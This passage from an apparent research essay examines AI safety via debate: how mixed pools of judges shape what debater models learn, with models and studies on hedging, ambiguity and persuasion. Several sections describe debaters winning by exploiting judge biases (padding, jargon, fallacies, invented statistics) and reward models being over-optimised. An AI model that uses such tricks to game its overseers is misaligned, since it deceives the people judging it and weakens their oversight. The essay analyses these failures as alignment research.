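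The proposed remedy is a reward model that gives each reply a range of scores instead of a single one. The spread shows where people with different criteria would disagree. In one version of this model, differences between replies accounted for only 53% of the variation in scores on the mixed data, compared with 89% and 77% on the two halves separately. The same measurement might reveal unlabelled types of judge in a debate pool.

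The reward can also take the spread into account. When the team scored each reply by the lowest score in its range, another version's preference for unsafe replies fell from 32.1% to 13.4%, and it remained just as good at picking the more helpful reply. A debater rewarded this way would lose more reward for alienating a minority of judges than it would under an ordinary average, but it would no longer be maximising its win rate.

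### How much the verdicts can hide

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out how much average utility training can lose because comparisons leave out how strong people's preferences are. They measured this loss as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the trained policy. A distortion of 1 means no loss.

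In their model, each user's utility u for an output lies between 0 and 1. Users choose logistically, picking x over y with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))). The larger β is, the more reliably users choose the output they prefer.

The central construction is a minority with strong preferences that can't be detected from win rates. One user in five values option A at 1 and everything else at 0. The other four value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. With β = 5, the minority picks A over any alternative 99% of the time and the majority picks it 38% of the time, so A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. The alternatives also tie with one another. Nothing in the results favours A, yet its average utility is 0.20 and that of every alternative is 0.08.

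This again happens because the logistic curve flattens. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it shifts their choices only about four times as far from an even split, and the majority has four times as many people.

Gölz and colleagues prove that when there are many options and each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)), which is about 2.5 for β = 5. Standard RLHF does worse, with a distortion of at least about β when β is large. Its distortion can grow exponentially with β when training has to keep the model close to its starting point, as it normally does.

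An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible distortion guarantee. It looks for a policy that no rival policy beats more than half the time. Self-play debate has a similar aim, but it doesn't necessarily inherit the guarantee. Distortion measures the benefit to people who have to use the output that training selects, and a judge doesn't have to use a speech after the debate. Anyone applying the guarantee to debate would first have to define what a judge gains from a good speech. The verdict also depends partly on which side the judge favoured beforehand, which isn't evidence of the quality of either speech.

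The loss of information carries over more easily. If a fifth of the judges find a speech decisive and the rest find it slightly worse than its rivals, its overall win rate can still be average. A debater trained on that win rate can't learn that the speech is so effective with that fifth, no matter how many debates it takes part in.

Recording which verdicts came from the same judge might help. Gölz and colleagues point out that when users make several comparisons each, a method could in principle detect the minority from the pattern in each person's choices. Many familiar voting rules don't use these patterns and remain subject to the same bound. Giving each judge an anonymous number would at least preserve the pattern, even if the organisers never record anyone's values.

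### How human debaters deal with mixed judges

Competitive debaters in American schools and colleges face a similar problem. According to *Judging Debate*, tournaments usually have one judge decide each preliminary round and a panel decide each elimination round. Some judges are former debaters who follow fast, technical arguments, and some are parents who have never judged before.

Debaters usually adjust their arguments to the judge, which coaches call judge adaptation. *Advanced CX Judge Adaptation*, a set of training slides from UIL, the organisation that runs school contests in Texas, sorts judges into types and gives advice for each. With a judge who enjoys unconventional arguments, debaters can use the ones they have been holding back, and may even run arguments that contradict each other. Lay judges don't know debate jargon and won't take detailed notes. Eichenberg claims in *Judge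 Adaptation from a Debater's Perspective* that a team that doesn't adapt to its judge will most likely lose.

A team needs only two votes to win on a panel of three judges. If the judges are two former debaters and a parent, the team can speak at full speed, use jargon and ignore the parent, as long as it secures the other two votes. An AI debater facing a single unknown judge from a pool has more to lose by ignoring some of the judges. If a third of the pool are lay judges and the debater gives up on them, it loses nearly a third of its debates.

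Writing off a judge makes sense as a strategy, but the evidence that debaters do it, or that it works, is very weak. As of October 2026, no published count had been found of how often teams write off a panel member or how those teams fare. The evidence is mostly advice from coaches and former competitors, who rely on memories of their own rounds and have no comparison group.

Under the National Debate Tournament's *Elim Judge Placement Amendment*, organisers fill elimination panels largely from judges whom both teams have listed as preferred, so the panels aren't random draws from a fixed pool. Results from such panels would be weak evidence about judges whom debaters try to avoid.

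The debate teacher Baldwin makes the most detailed argument against adaptation in *Rethinking Judge Adaptation*, an essay for the debate magazine *Rostrum*. He thinks students know far too little about their judges to adapt to them, and in practice just sort them into "smart" and "stupid". He adds that most students have only one style. He describes students who ask for his preferences before a round and then ignore them, apparently because they can't change their habits at short notice.

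Baldwin suggests that debaters end up with the style that suits their most predictable audience. The same kind of college student judges at most tournaments and always rewards fast, obscure speeches. A debater may also meet two parents at each tournament, but they are different parents with different tastes, so there is nothing consistent to learn from them. Suppose 40% of the pool are former debaters with the same tastes, and 60% are lay judges split evenly into six types, each 10% of the pool. The former debaters are then the most common judge type, so a majority appeal targets them even though most judges are lay people.

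Baldwin also suggests that debaters speak too fast and leave arguments half-finished because this takes less effort than speaking well. His observations can't distinguish this explanation from the previous one. An AI debater wouldn't speak this way to save effort, but it might still settle first on whatever style is easiest to learn.

He would rather have students develop a single clear style that works for an engineer, a homemaker and a former debater alike. He compares this to drawing one large circle around many points instead of a tiny circle around each. This style is close to a general argument, at least in its delivery. But he recommends it because he thinks it makes students better speakers, even if they lose some rounds, so his essay isn't evidence that the style wins more rounds.

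## When does an argument aimed at several audiences at once win?

A debater that doesn't know which type of judge it faces can put both the health appeal and the liberty appeal into one speech. It can also word a single claim so loosely that each type of judge reads its own wishes into it, much as negotiators word a joint statement so that every party can sign. Both are hedged arguments, but they win under different conditions.

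A speech for the car ban might make two appeals side by side: "Children on the busiest roads will have fewer asthma attacks, and people without cars will be free to walk and cycle where traffic now keeps them away." Every judge hears both appeals and knows which one matters to them.

An ambiguous version might be "The ban will come with sensible exemptions." A health-first judge may picture an exemption for ambulances and little else, while a liberty-first judge may picture one for anyone with a good reason to drive, so each thinks the debater has promised the ban they want.

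### Two appeals in one speech

Suppose the side-by-side speech leads with health and wins 72% of health-first judges and 58% of liberty-first judges. In the 60/40 pool, it wins 0.6 × 0.72 + 0.4 × 0.58, or 66% of debates, which beats the general argument's 62%. If each type strongly dislikes hearing the other's appeal, the figures might instead be 55% and 45%. The speech would then win 51% of debates, fewer than the general argument or the health appeal alone (60%).

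These win rates are assumptions, like the others in the car-ban example. The logistic model from the previous section shows when a hedge would win. If a judge of either type starts undecided, with a score of 0, a full speech that matches the judge's values must raise the score by 2.20 to give the 0.90 win rate in the original payoff table. A full speech that appeals to the other type's values must lower the score by 1.73 to give the 0.15 win rate.

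When the debater gives half its time to each appeal, the matching half keeps some fraction k of its force and the other half keeps some fraction a of its power to annoy. The judge's score is

2.20k − 1.73a

and it has to exceed 0.49 for the hedge to beat the general argument.

| Annoyance that remains when the debater halves the unwelcome appeal (a) | Force the welcome appeal must keep (k) |
|---|---|
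| None | 22% |
| A quarter | 42% |
| Half | 62% |
| Three quarters | 81% |
| All of it | More than 100%, so the hedge can't win |

If halving an appeal halved both its benefit with judges who welcome it and its harm with judges it annoys, the hedged speech would win only 56% of debates. So the hedge depends on the benefit falling by less than half or the harm falling by more than half. The first is plausible if one sentence about asthma is enough to remind a health-first judge of everything that matters to her. But a liberty-first judge who takes any mention of public health as a sign of nannying may react as badly to one sentence as to ten, and then no way of dividing the speech will work.

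A strict word limit makes hedging harder. The 50-word cap in some of Kenton and colleagues' runs would leave a debater making two appeals about 25 words for each, with no room for evidence. A generous limit makes hedging easier, but it also exposes each type of judge to more of what that type dislikes.

When an effective hedge is available, the majority must be larger before appealing to it alone is the best choice. With the 72% and 58% speech available, the health appeal becomes the best choice only once about 70% of the judges put health first, up from 63%.

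Hersh and Schaffner (2013), in *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity*, offer some evidence on how people react to an appeal meant for someone else. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Barack and Mitt, take note*, they showed four groups of potential voters messages from a fictional congressional candidate. Voters rarely preferred a message aimed at their own group to a general one. Voters outside the targeted group penalised the candidate enough to cancel any gain from targeting.

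In the table's terms, that suggests a welcome appeal has a weak effect and annoyance lasts, which favors the general argument over the hedge. But a side-by-side speech also offers the annoyed listener something, so the penalty might be smaller than it was for Williams.

The two halves also have to be consistent. The same ban can lead to both fewer asthma attacks and safer cycling. But if the debater promises health-first judges a ban strict enough to clear the air, and promises liberty-first judges that anyone who needs to drive still can, it has described two different bans. The promises can't both be true, though either might be, and an opponent can point this out to either type of judge.

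### Wording that each judge reads in its own way

Ambiguous wording avoids that contradiction because it states neither promise. Political scientists have long asked why voters would accept this. *The Strategy of Ambiguity* (Shepsle, 1972) treats a vague candidate as a lottery over policies. For example, a voter who hears "sensible exemptions" might think a strict ban and a loose one equally likely.

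In Shepsle's model, policies lie along a line and each voter has one favourite point on it. The incumbent must stand at a single point, while the challenger must offer a lottery. According to the summary in *Ambiguity in Election Games* (Aragones and Postlewaite, 1999), the challenger can win only if a majority of voters like taking risks and have favourite points close to the median voter's. Aragones and Postlewaite find this explanation unconvincing because it relies on voters who like taking risks.

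Their own model works without such a taste. Three equally large cities compete to become a country's capital. Everyone strongly wants their own city to win and barely cares which of the other two wins if it doesn't. If one candidate is known to favour city A, the other can use the "not A" message from the three-voter election to win the voters in both B and C, who prefer a decent chance of getting their own city to the certainty of A. The options can't be averaged, because no city lies between B and C in the way that a moderate tax rate lies between a high one and a low one.

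In the formal version, each voter values the best of three options at 1, the worst at 0 and the middle one at x. Preferences are "intense" when x is below 0.5. The candidates' records limit what they can make voters believe, so each candidate must leave voters with at least some minimum belief in the option the candidate really favours.

The car ban fits this model if the two types of judges rank the options differently. Suppose health-first judges want a strict ban and think a loose one is worse than none, because it would bring disruption without clean air. Liberty-first judges want a loose ban and think a strict one is worse than none. Both types rank no ban second and value it at x. Promising a strict ban wins the 60% of judges who put health first, and promising a loose one wins the other 40%. A debater who mentions only "sensible exemptions" can win everyone if each type gives its preferred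 version a probability above x.

That is easy when x is 0.2. When x is 0.4, each version needs a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. When x is above 0.5, the trick fails if all the judges hold the same beliefs, but it can still work if each type of judge assumes that the exemptions will suit it.

The model fits only when the question leaves some details unspecified. If the organisers attach the full text of the ban, the exemptions are no longer vague and the debater can be ambiguous only about its reasons. A judge also doesn't have to live with the policy, so may care less about the gamble than a voter would.

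### What honest talk would require

The debater might know which exemptions the council plans. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) studies whether someone with such private knowledge can tell the truth and be believed. In the model, a sender knows which of two situations is real, but two receivers don't. Each receiver chooses between two actions, and which is better for her depends on the situation. The sender can send any message without penalty, and nobody can check whether it is true. The sender's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from the two receivers' actions.

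Speaking in public can make a sender more honest than speaking in private. A firm would like bond raters to think its profits are high and its union to think they are low, so neither would believe what the firm told it privately. If the firm has to tell both the same thing, a lie that helps with one audience hurts with the other, and the truth may become its best option. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. Speaking in public can also make communication worse, because a strong reason to deceive one audience can stop the sender from being believed by another that would have trusted it in private.

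A debater that doesn't know which judge it will face is always addressing the whole pool. If judges in the 60/40 pool believed whatever the debater said about the exemptions, it would always claim that the ban was strict, because most of them want a strict ban. Judges who understood this would ignore the claim. The debater would have nothing to gain by lying only if the pool were evenly split, because either claim would then win half the judges.

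Even then, the debater would prefer to reveal nothing. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss with two employees who both hope for the same promotion. If the boss announces the decision, the employee passed over leaves, but if the boss keeps it secret, both may stay. Similarly, a debater facing an evenly split pool wins half the judges if it reveals the exemptions and could win them all if it doesn't.

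In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov ran a game of this kind in the laboratory. Senders passed on more information when honest talk was possible in theory than when it wasn't, and adding a second audience clearly changed how they communicated with the first. In a debate, though, an opponent who has the council's draft can read out the list of exemptions.

### How real voters treat vagueness

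Tomz and Van Houweling (2009), in *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, tested whether candidates lose votes by being vague. In August 2007, they asked 1,001 American adults to place themselves on a seven-point scale, from a large increase in government services to a large decrease. Each person then chose between a candidate at one exact point and a candidate who covered three neighbouring points, for example by promising to "increase services" without saying how much. Half the participants saw the candidates' party labels, and the other half saw candidates identified only by letters.

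Vagueness hardly hurt candidates. When a voter stood equally far from the exact candidate and from the middle of the vague candidate's range, 48% chose the vague candidate without party labels and 56% did with them. The researchers also gave the same people matched choices in which an exact candidate at the middle of that range replaced the vague one. Being vague gained a candidate 0.8 percentage points without labels and 2.1 with them, though the 0.8-point gain could easily be chance.

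The vague candidate's support depended largely on where the exact candidate stood. Without labels, the vague candidate won 64% of voters who stood halfway between the two. But when the exact candidate stood in the middle of the vague candidate's range, only 32% chose the vague one. Most people preferred a moderate increase to an unspecified one.

Party labels helped because people guessed that a vague candidate from their own party stood 0.32 points closer to them than the middle of the range. Their guesses about the other party's candidates showed no clear bias. Becoming vague gained a candidate 5.3 percentage points among members of the candidate's own party, an estimate based on only 114 matched choices, and caused no net loss among members of the other party.

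AI debaters carry no party label, so the results without labels are the better guide. In those results, vagueness neither helped nor hurt much. Still, a judge who already leans towards the ban might treat its defender like a fellow party member and assume the exemptions are the ones they would choose. Ambiguity would then be most useful with judges who already nearly agree.

Voters' attitudes also mattered. Without labels, risk-averse voters were about 9 percentage points less likely to choose the vague candidate. So were voters who were extremely sure of their own position, though that estimate narrowly missed statistical significance.

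*Too Important to Ignore?* (2022) found a similar pattern in a survey experiment that measured how much voters cared about an issue. It used quadratic voting, in which people divide a limited budget of credits among issues and each extra vote for the same issue uses more credits than the last. The more an issue mattered to voters, the less they assumed that a vague politician agreed with them and the more they penalised the vagueness.

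This seems to contradict Aragones and Postlewaite's model, in which intense preferences favour ambiguity. But intensity there means a large gap between a voter's first and second choices, not how closely voters listen or how much they resent an evasive answer. Liberty-first judges care most about liberty, so they will probably notice vagueness about it first. Ambiguity may therefore be safer on points that no judge type treats as central.

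### Coded wording

A coded appeal, unlike a vague one, has a particular meaning for one audience and passes as ordinary language with everyone else. For example, a defender of the ban might argue that "people may do as they like until they harm someone else". A liberty-first judge who has read John Stuart Mill would recognize this as Mill's test for when a state may restrict freedom, while a health-first judge may take it only as a point about exhaust fumes.

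*White by Another Name?* tested a real example, the claim that Christians face bias in America, in four preregistered experiments with 4,307 participants. Reading about anti-Christian bias led White Christians, but not Black Christians, to perceive more bias against White people. White Christians also thought a politician concerned about anti-Christian bias was more willing to fight for White people than a comparison politician was. Yet they found this politician less offensive than one who talked openly about anti-White bias.

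Black Christians also found the coded version less offensive than the open one, but they still thought the politician unlikely to fight for Black people. In the side-by-side model, the coded wording lowers a but gives the second audience no appeal it welcomes. That improves on an open majority appeal, but a debater with a good side-by-side speech or general argument may not need it. These results are ratings of a politician, and nobody has shown that they would carry over to verdicts in a debate with an opponent.

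### What an opponent can do

Tomz and Van Houweling described their vague candidates in neutral language, and no rival attacked them. A debater's opponent has a strong incentive to attack, and can ask which exemptions count as sensible, show that two promises conflict, or tell each type of judge how the other type probably interpreted the argument.

That last reply does little against two appeals made side by side, because every judge has already heard both. It works much better against ambiguous or coded wording, which succeeds only while each audience is unaware of the other reading. Without knowing the judge's type, the opponent can tell the whole pool that the ban's defender wants some of them to imagine a strict ban and others a loose one, which gives both types a reason to be suspicious.

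Let e be the chance that the opponent exposes a hedge successfully, and suppose that exposure cuts the hedged argument's win rate from 66% to 51%. The hedge then beats the general argument only if

0.664 − 0.154e > 0.62

which means that e must be below about 29%. On these figures, the opponent can miss the hedge in two debates out of three and still make it a worse choice than the general argument.

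*Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of debate research at OpenAI in late 2019, describes how cross-examination makes ambiguous arguments easier to expose. Without it, a debater can use an ambiguous term and settle on a meaning only after hearing the attack. Cross-examination lets the opponent question an earlier version of the debater and quote the answer. The earlier version has no access to the later arguments, so it can't pick the meaning that suits them. If asked whether a plumber's van would be exempt, it has to risk losing votes from one type of judge or the other, or refuse to answer.

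Challenging a rival's vagueness worked in at least one famous case. Tomz and Van Houweling recall that Gary Hart's vagueness helped him in the 1984 Democratic primary until Walter Mondale asked him in a televised debate, "Where's the beef?" But they also analysed 429 statements about tax levels from American presidential and vice-presidential debates in 2007 and 2008, and about 52% left the size or direction of the change open, so having rivals on the same stage did not eliminate vagueness. Only about 1% of the statements were completely vague, so the candidates may have learned how much vagueness they could get away with.

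A demand for precision can fail because the judge doesn't mind vagueness. A judge who is unsure how strict a ban should be may prefer a debater who leaves the details to the council, and may find the opponent's questions petty. Political candidates also present vagueness as a virtue. When debate moderators asked Hillary Clinton about a cap on payroll taxes, she refused to commit and said a bipartisan process should come first.

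The attack also loses force when the debater making it is hedging too. A debater who argues against the ban by promising "better alternatives" can hardly criticise an opponent for promising "sensible exemptions". In one version of Aragones and Postlewaite's model, both candidates are uncertain about how intensely voters feel, and each must leave voters at least half convinced of the candidate's true favourite. If one option would beat each of the others head to head without being most voters' first choice, both candidates are as vague in equilibrium as their records allow.

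Adding enough candidates rules out ambiguity in equilibrium, because some candidate can always gain by making a clear promise to a neglected group. If the smallest group of voters with a shared favourite makes up 10% of the electorate, eleven candidates are enough. Debate has only two sides, so this effect doesn't prevent ambiguity there.

A debater's opponent also can't use the reply that worked best in Tomz and Van Houweling's experiment. In an election, a rival can beat a vague candidate by taking a precise position in the middle of the candidate's range. But a debate opponent is assigned to argue against the ban, so it can't propose a precise, moderate ban of its own and can only try to make the debater commit to one version.

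### Honest doubt and several good reasons

A debater may qualify a speech for reasons other than trying to please everyone. If the council hasn't decided which vans to exempt, "nobody knows yet" is the most accurate answer. If the ban would reduce asthma and also make cycling safer, a debater who mentions both gives two good reasons for it. The second speech still counts as a hedged argument under the definition used here, which depends on whom the appeals reach, not whether they are sincere.

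Asking for details helps tell these cases apart. A debater with an honest doubt can explain what is unknown, what would settle it and how each outcome would affect the case for the ban, and it gives every judge the same answer. A debater who uses "sensible exemptions" to win over both types of judge has to avoid that explanation, because describing the possible bans would remind each type of the version it dislikes. When a debater makes two appeals side by side, the test is whether both claims are true of the same ban.

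The reward does not distinguish between admitting uncertainty and dodging a question. If judges punish every unclear answer, the debater will learn to avoid both, and its opponent will learn to treat any admission of doubt as evasion. A debater who replies that 12% of vans will be exempt may then beat one who admits that nobody has decided, unless the second debater can show that the figure is made up.

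## Are the arguments that win over every judge the sound ones?

An argument can work on every type of judge because it contains evidence that they all recognise as good, or because it exploits a bias they share, such as a liking for precise numbers or long answers. For example, if a debater invents the claim that 12% of vans will be exempt from the car ban, the figure may impress health-first and liberty-first judges equally. It is then a general argument, even though it is false. Mixed pools give a debater more reason to use general arguments, but the ones it learns may not be sound.

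### What mixing the judges changes

Suppose a debater has a fixed amount of effort to put into a speech, and each unit of effort changes the judge's score for the debater. A unit spent on evidence adds v with every judge. A unit spent on exploiting a shared bias adds b with every judge. A unit spent on a majority appeal adds t with the most common judge type, whose share of the pool is m, and costs t with everyone else. Averaged over the pool, the majority appeal therefore adds

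m·t − (1 − m)·t = t(2m − 1)

This is 0.2t in a 60/40 pool and zero in an evenly split pool. Evidence still adds v and shared bias still adds b, because both work on every judge. The table uses assumed values of v = 1, b = 1.2 and t = 3.

| Pool | Evidence | Shared bias | Majority appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed judge | 1 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 90/10 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 70/30 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 60/40 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
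| 50/50 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 |

With these numbers, a debater trained on a fixed health-first judge would talk about asthma. If the organisers replaced that judge with a 60/40 pool, the debater would pad its speeches instead. Evidence would not be its best choice in any of the five pools. If b were 0.8 instead of 1.2, the same change would make evidence the best choice. So mixing the judges weakens majority appeals, but what replaces them depends on whether v or b is larger, which the mix does not affect.

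This doesn't depend on the scores being linear. In the logistic model, a higher score helps more with undecided judges than with safe ones, but for any given judge type the curve multiplies the value of evidence and the value of shared bias by the same factor. As long as v and b are the same for every type, their ratio doesn't change from pool to pool. The value of the majority appeal is less certain because it depends on which type is undecided.

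In a factual dispute, v will usually be larger for the debater who is right, because more good evidence supports that side. Padding takes both debaters about the same effort. Suppose v is 1.5 for the truthful debater and 0.7 for its opponent, and b is 1.2 for both. Then the truthful debater does best with evidence, and its opponent does best with padding. In self-play, one model argues both sides, so it could learn to be honest when the evidence is good and to pad when it isn't.

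### Biases that only some judges have

If a share s of the judges have a weakness, and exploiting it adds c with them and nothing with the others, it adds s·c on average. When c = 3 and evidence adds v = 1 on average, exploiting the weakness beats evidence only if more than a third of the judges have it. If the other judges dislike the trick enough to subtract 1, more than half of the pool must have the weakness.

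Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, found possible examples among AI judges of legal disputes. They took 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each party. Twenty judge set-ups, some of them the same model with different amounts of reasoning, then decided the cases by reading the same pairs of arguments, one from each side.

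When one advocate made more separate points than the other, the two Gemini 3 Pro set-ups sided with that advocate 43% and 45% of the time, while the four Qwen3 set-ups did so between 55% and 59% of the time. If those figures reflect the effect of adding a point, an extra point would barely help a debater in a pool split evenly between Gemini and Qwen judges. But Suttle and Lillis didn't vary the number of points on its own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the most points as an advocate, so the Qwen judges might have favored something else about its writing.

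When the researchers repeated some trials with the order of the parties reversed, five judge set-ups tended to favour the party presented second and at least two favoured the party presented first. Even judges built in similar ways can therefore have opposite biases. A debater usually can't choose when it speaks, though, and organisers can cancel this bias by randomising the order.

A mixed pool can also reduce the reward for presenting evidence if some of the judges can't follow it. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties, GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning changed its verdict in 58% of trials. In a separate test, it first decided each case without any arguments, then read an argument for the opposite result, and changed its verdict 82% of the time. It seems that almost any argument can sway this judge, but that it can hardly tell which of two arguments is better.

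For a judge like that, v is close to zero. If only a share e of the judges can follow evidence, evidence adds e·v on average, while appealing to a bias that every judge has still adds b. With v = 1 and b = 0.8, padding becomes the better choice once more than a fifth of the judges can't follow evidence. Organisers who add weaker judges for variety could therefore end up with less honest debaters.

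### Four rhetorical tricks tried on people

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* tests whether rhetoric can move human judges regardless of who is right. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues took four detective stories with known solutions and had language models debate which of two suspects was guilty. They wrote a plain debate for each story, then made versions in which one side used one of four rhetorical tricks. The side using the trick accused the real culprit in half of these versions and an innocent suspect in the other half. Each version had two variants, which brought the total to 68 debates, including the four plain ones.

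Each of the 369 participants read one debate and chose a suspect. On average, the four tricks shifted verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). None had a statistically significant effect on its own.

| Trick | What the debater did | Estimated shift in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Gave a longer argument with an extra supporting reason | 11.1 (−0.8 to 22.3) |
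| Anchoring | Moved previously introduced information so that it framed what followed | 9.2 (−2.4 to 20.4) |
| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or technical language | 7.2 (−3.9 to 17.8) |
| Fallacies | Connected the facts with faulty reasoning | 7.1 (−3.9 to 18.0) |

The estimates are close together, and a test found no evidence that they really differ. The verbosity result is also hard to interpret. The longer speeches contained an extra relevant reason, so a reader who found them more convincing wasn't necessarily making a mistake. In the model's terms, some of the 11.1 points could be v instead of b.

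Liu and colleagues showed each debate they generated to six judge models from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families and compared the verdicts with those on the plain version. They kept a debate only if at least one model's verdict moved towards the side using the trick and none moved away from it, and they regenerated the rest.

This is a mild form of selection against a pool of judges, because a trick passed if it changed just one model's verdict. In 38 of the 64 debates with a trick, only one of the six models changed its verdict. The tricks that passed still worked on people, whose verdicts played no part in the selection. The study had no comparison group of unscreened debates, so the tricks might have worked on people just as well without the screening. But the result is at least a reason to worry that rhetoric tuned on a few models can also work on human judges.

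An average shift of 8.6 points also doesn't show that everyone shares the bias. Nearly all readers may have become slightly more likely to believe one side, or a minority may have become much more likely to. If the human judges were drawn at random from the same population, the training reward would be the same in either case, but the difference would matter if the organisers later changed the pool.

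The opponent in these debates had no chance to respond to the tricks, because the researchers added jargon or a fallacy to one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged from the plain debate. An opponent trained to win might have learned to point out the fallacy or restate the jargon in ordinary words, so the 8.6-point shift may overstate how much a trick would help when the opponent can respond.

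There is some evidence that this would help. The 88 participants who correctly said which side had used a trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. However, participants answered that question after giving their verdict, so those who had already rejected a side may have been quicker to call it manipulative. Only 11% of participants identified the particular trick.

The tricks came from instructions in the debaters' prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that debaters would discover them in training. But if they did, the reward would favour the tricks, because a debater could use the same jargon for either side and with any judge, without learning anything about the side or the judge.

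### When persuasive debaters help the judge

An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) held debates about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judge couldn't. They made the debaters more persuasive without training them. In the simplest method, a debater wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and GPT-4-Turbo, which hadn't seen the story either, picked the one most likely to persuade a judge.

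Making debaters more persuasive made the judge more accurate, even though nobody used the correct answers to do it. The stronger a debater was overall, the more it gained from being assigned the correct answer. With the most persuasive debaters, model judges chose the correct answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without any help.

GPT-4-Turbo had picked the arguments, but stronger debaters also led to more accurate verdicts when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the debates. Both judges were less accurate than GPT-4-Turbo. Arguments chosen to persuade one model therefore also worked on others, and in this setting they mostly helped the side that was right.

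Selecting for persuasion had the opposite effect in consultancy, where the model had no opponent. Judges became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive. Whether the selection helped judges therefore depended on the presence of an opponent, which suggests that being persuasive didn't make the arguments sound.

Khan and colleagues also made evidence unusually strong and reduced two shared biases before measuring anything. Debaters could quote the story, and software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. The model judges were biased towards longer answers and a particular position on the page, so the researchers capped arguments at 150 words and had the models judge each debate twice, with the debaters' positions swapped. Kenton and colleagues needed a similar length cap. In the model's terms, the quotations raised v and the caps lowered b.

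The researchers expect that, without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could make up another version of the story. A judge who can't read the story would have no way to notice. Choosing the best of 16 drafts also gives a debater much less chance to find a judge's weaknesses than the thousands of rounds of training in the Google DeepMind experiment, where the critic learned to exploit the judge. The 2024 result is good evidence that general arguments can be sound, but weaker evidence that they stay sound when the judges can't check much and the debaters have trained for a long time.

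### When twenty judges prefer the same advocate

The legal experiment covers questions with no agreed answer, so Suttle and Lillis couldn't measure accuracy. Instead, they assigned the four advocates to the parties at random and measured how often each advocate won. If a judge decided only on the merits, every advocate would win about half the time. The stronger advocate won roughly 58% to 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, the range was 63% to over 90%.

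The judges largely agreed on which models were persuasive. GPT-4o was the weakest advocate with every judge, and GPT-5.1 was usually the strongest. So whatever made GPT-5.1's arguments effective worked on judges from several companies, whether or not the judges used extended reasoning.

The judges may have been responding to better legal content. To check, the researchers had copies of the same advocate argue against each other, and gave one copy a summary of the lawyers' arguments from the real case. The informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, between 51% and 68% of the time. The judges also tended to be more sensitive to the quality of the advocate in American cases, where they presumably knew the law best, than in Irish ones. Both results suggest that the judges were responding partly to the law.

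Giving all four advocates the real arguments narrowed the gaps between them for 14 of the 20 judges, but never by a statistically significant amount. If content explained everything, the advocates should have become much more equal. The researchers conclude that content plays some role, but they can't say how much of the rest is style.

They also asked two law graduates to compare 180 pairs of arguments and say which would be more likely to persuade a judge. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges had. Neither rated GPT-4o lowest, although every model judge had found it the least persuasive. The model judges may share preferences that people don't have, in which case an argument that persuades twenty of them may be less generally persuasive than it seems.

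I would not put much weight on that comparison, because the graduates barely agreed with each other. They chose the same argument in 100 of the 180 pairs, and chance alone would give about 90. They were also comparing two arguments for the same party, while the models were choosing between opposing parties. A larger group of lawyers might well have agreed with the models about GPT-4o.

### People who move together

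There is a good deal of evidence that the same argument moves different groups of people in the same direction. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock reports that across many survey experiments, people who disagreed about an issue tended to move towards the position that a piece of information supported, and by similar amounts. They still disagreed afterwards because they had started from different positions. Coppock's claim is about information, not group cues such as a party's endorsement, which can attract one group and repel another.

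The linear model assumes that, for v and b, the same words add the same amount with every type. Group cues behave more like t.

However, parallel movement doesn't show whether the argument was sound. If a false figure raises every group's support for the ban by five points, the groups have moved in parallel, just as they would have if the figure were true. Coppock's findings are therefore evidence that some arguments persuade people across groups, but they don't help distinguish persuasion by evidence from persuasion by shared bias.

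Research on AI persuasion suggests that arguments that persuade many people can be hard to tell apart from sound ones. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. Tailoring the conversation to each person made relatively little difference to how persuasive the models were. They were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

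People have good reason to be persuaded by facts, but they usually can't check a dozen of them during a conversation. A model that makes more claims than it can support benefits from the same tendency that makes honest evidence persuasive. If a judge credits a debater for claiming that 12% of vans will be exempt, that credit is part of v if the figure is true and part of b if it is false, and the judge may not know which.

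These conversations had no opponent and no verified quotations, which were two of the main safeguards in the story debates. Together, the studies suggest that general arguments may be sound only if the judge can tell a real fact from an invented one, either by checking it directly or by seeing the opponent expose it. Adding more judges who can't do either won't make the arguments sounder.

### Why a larger pool may keep the same flaws

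Averaging the verdicts of several judges seems an obvious way to keep a debater from winning by fooling just one. Researchers have tried this with ensembles, which are groups of reward models that score the same output.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested ensembles of reward models, using a separate "gold" reward model to stand in for the truth. Over-optimisation occurs when a model keeps gaining reward from the ensemble while its gold score falls. An ensemble almost always gave better results than a single reward model. But averaging the ensemble's scores still led to over-optimisation when the preference data contained 25% noise and the researchers used the average to select the best of many answers.

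Two more cautious rules avoided this. One took the lowest score from any member of the ensemble, and the other subtracted a penalty when the members disagreed. In reinforcement learning, these rules reduced over-optimisation, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the starting model.

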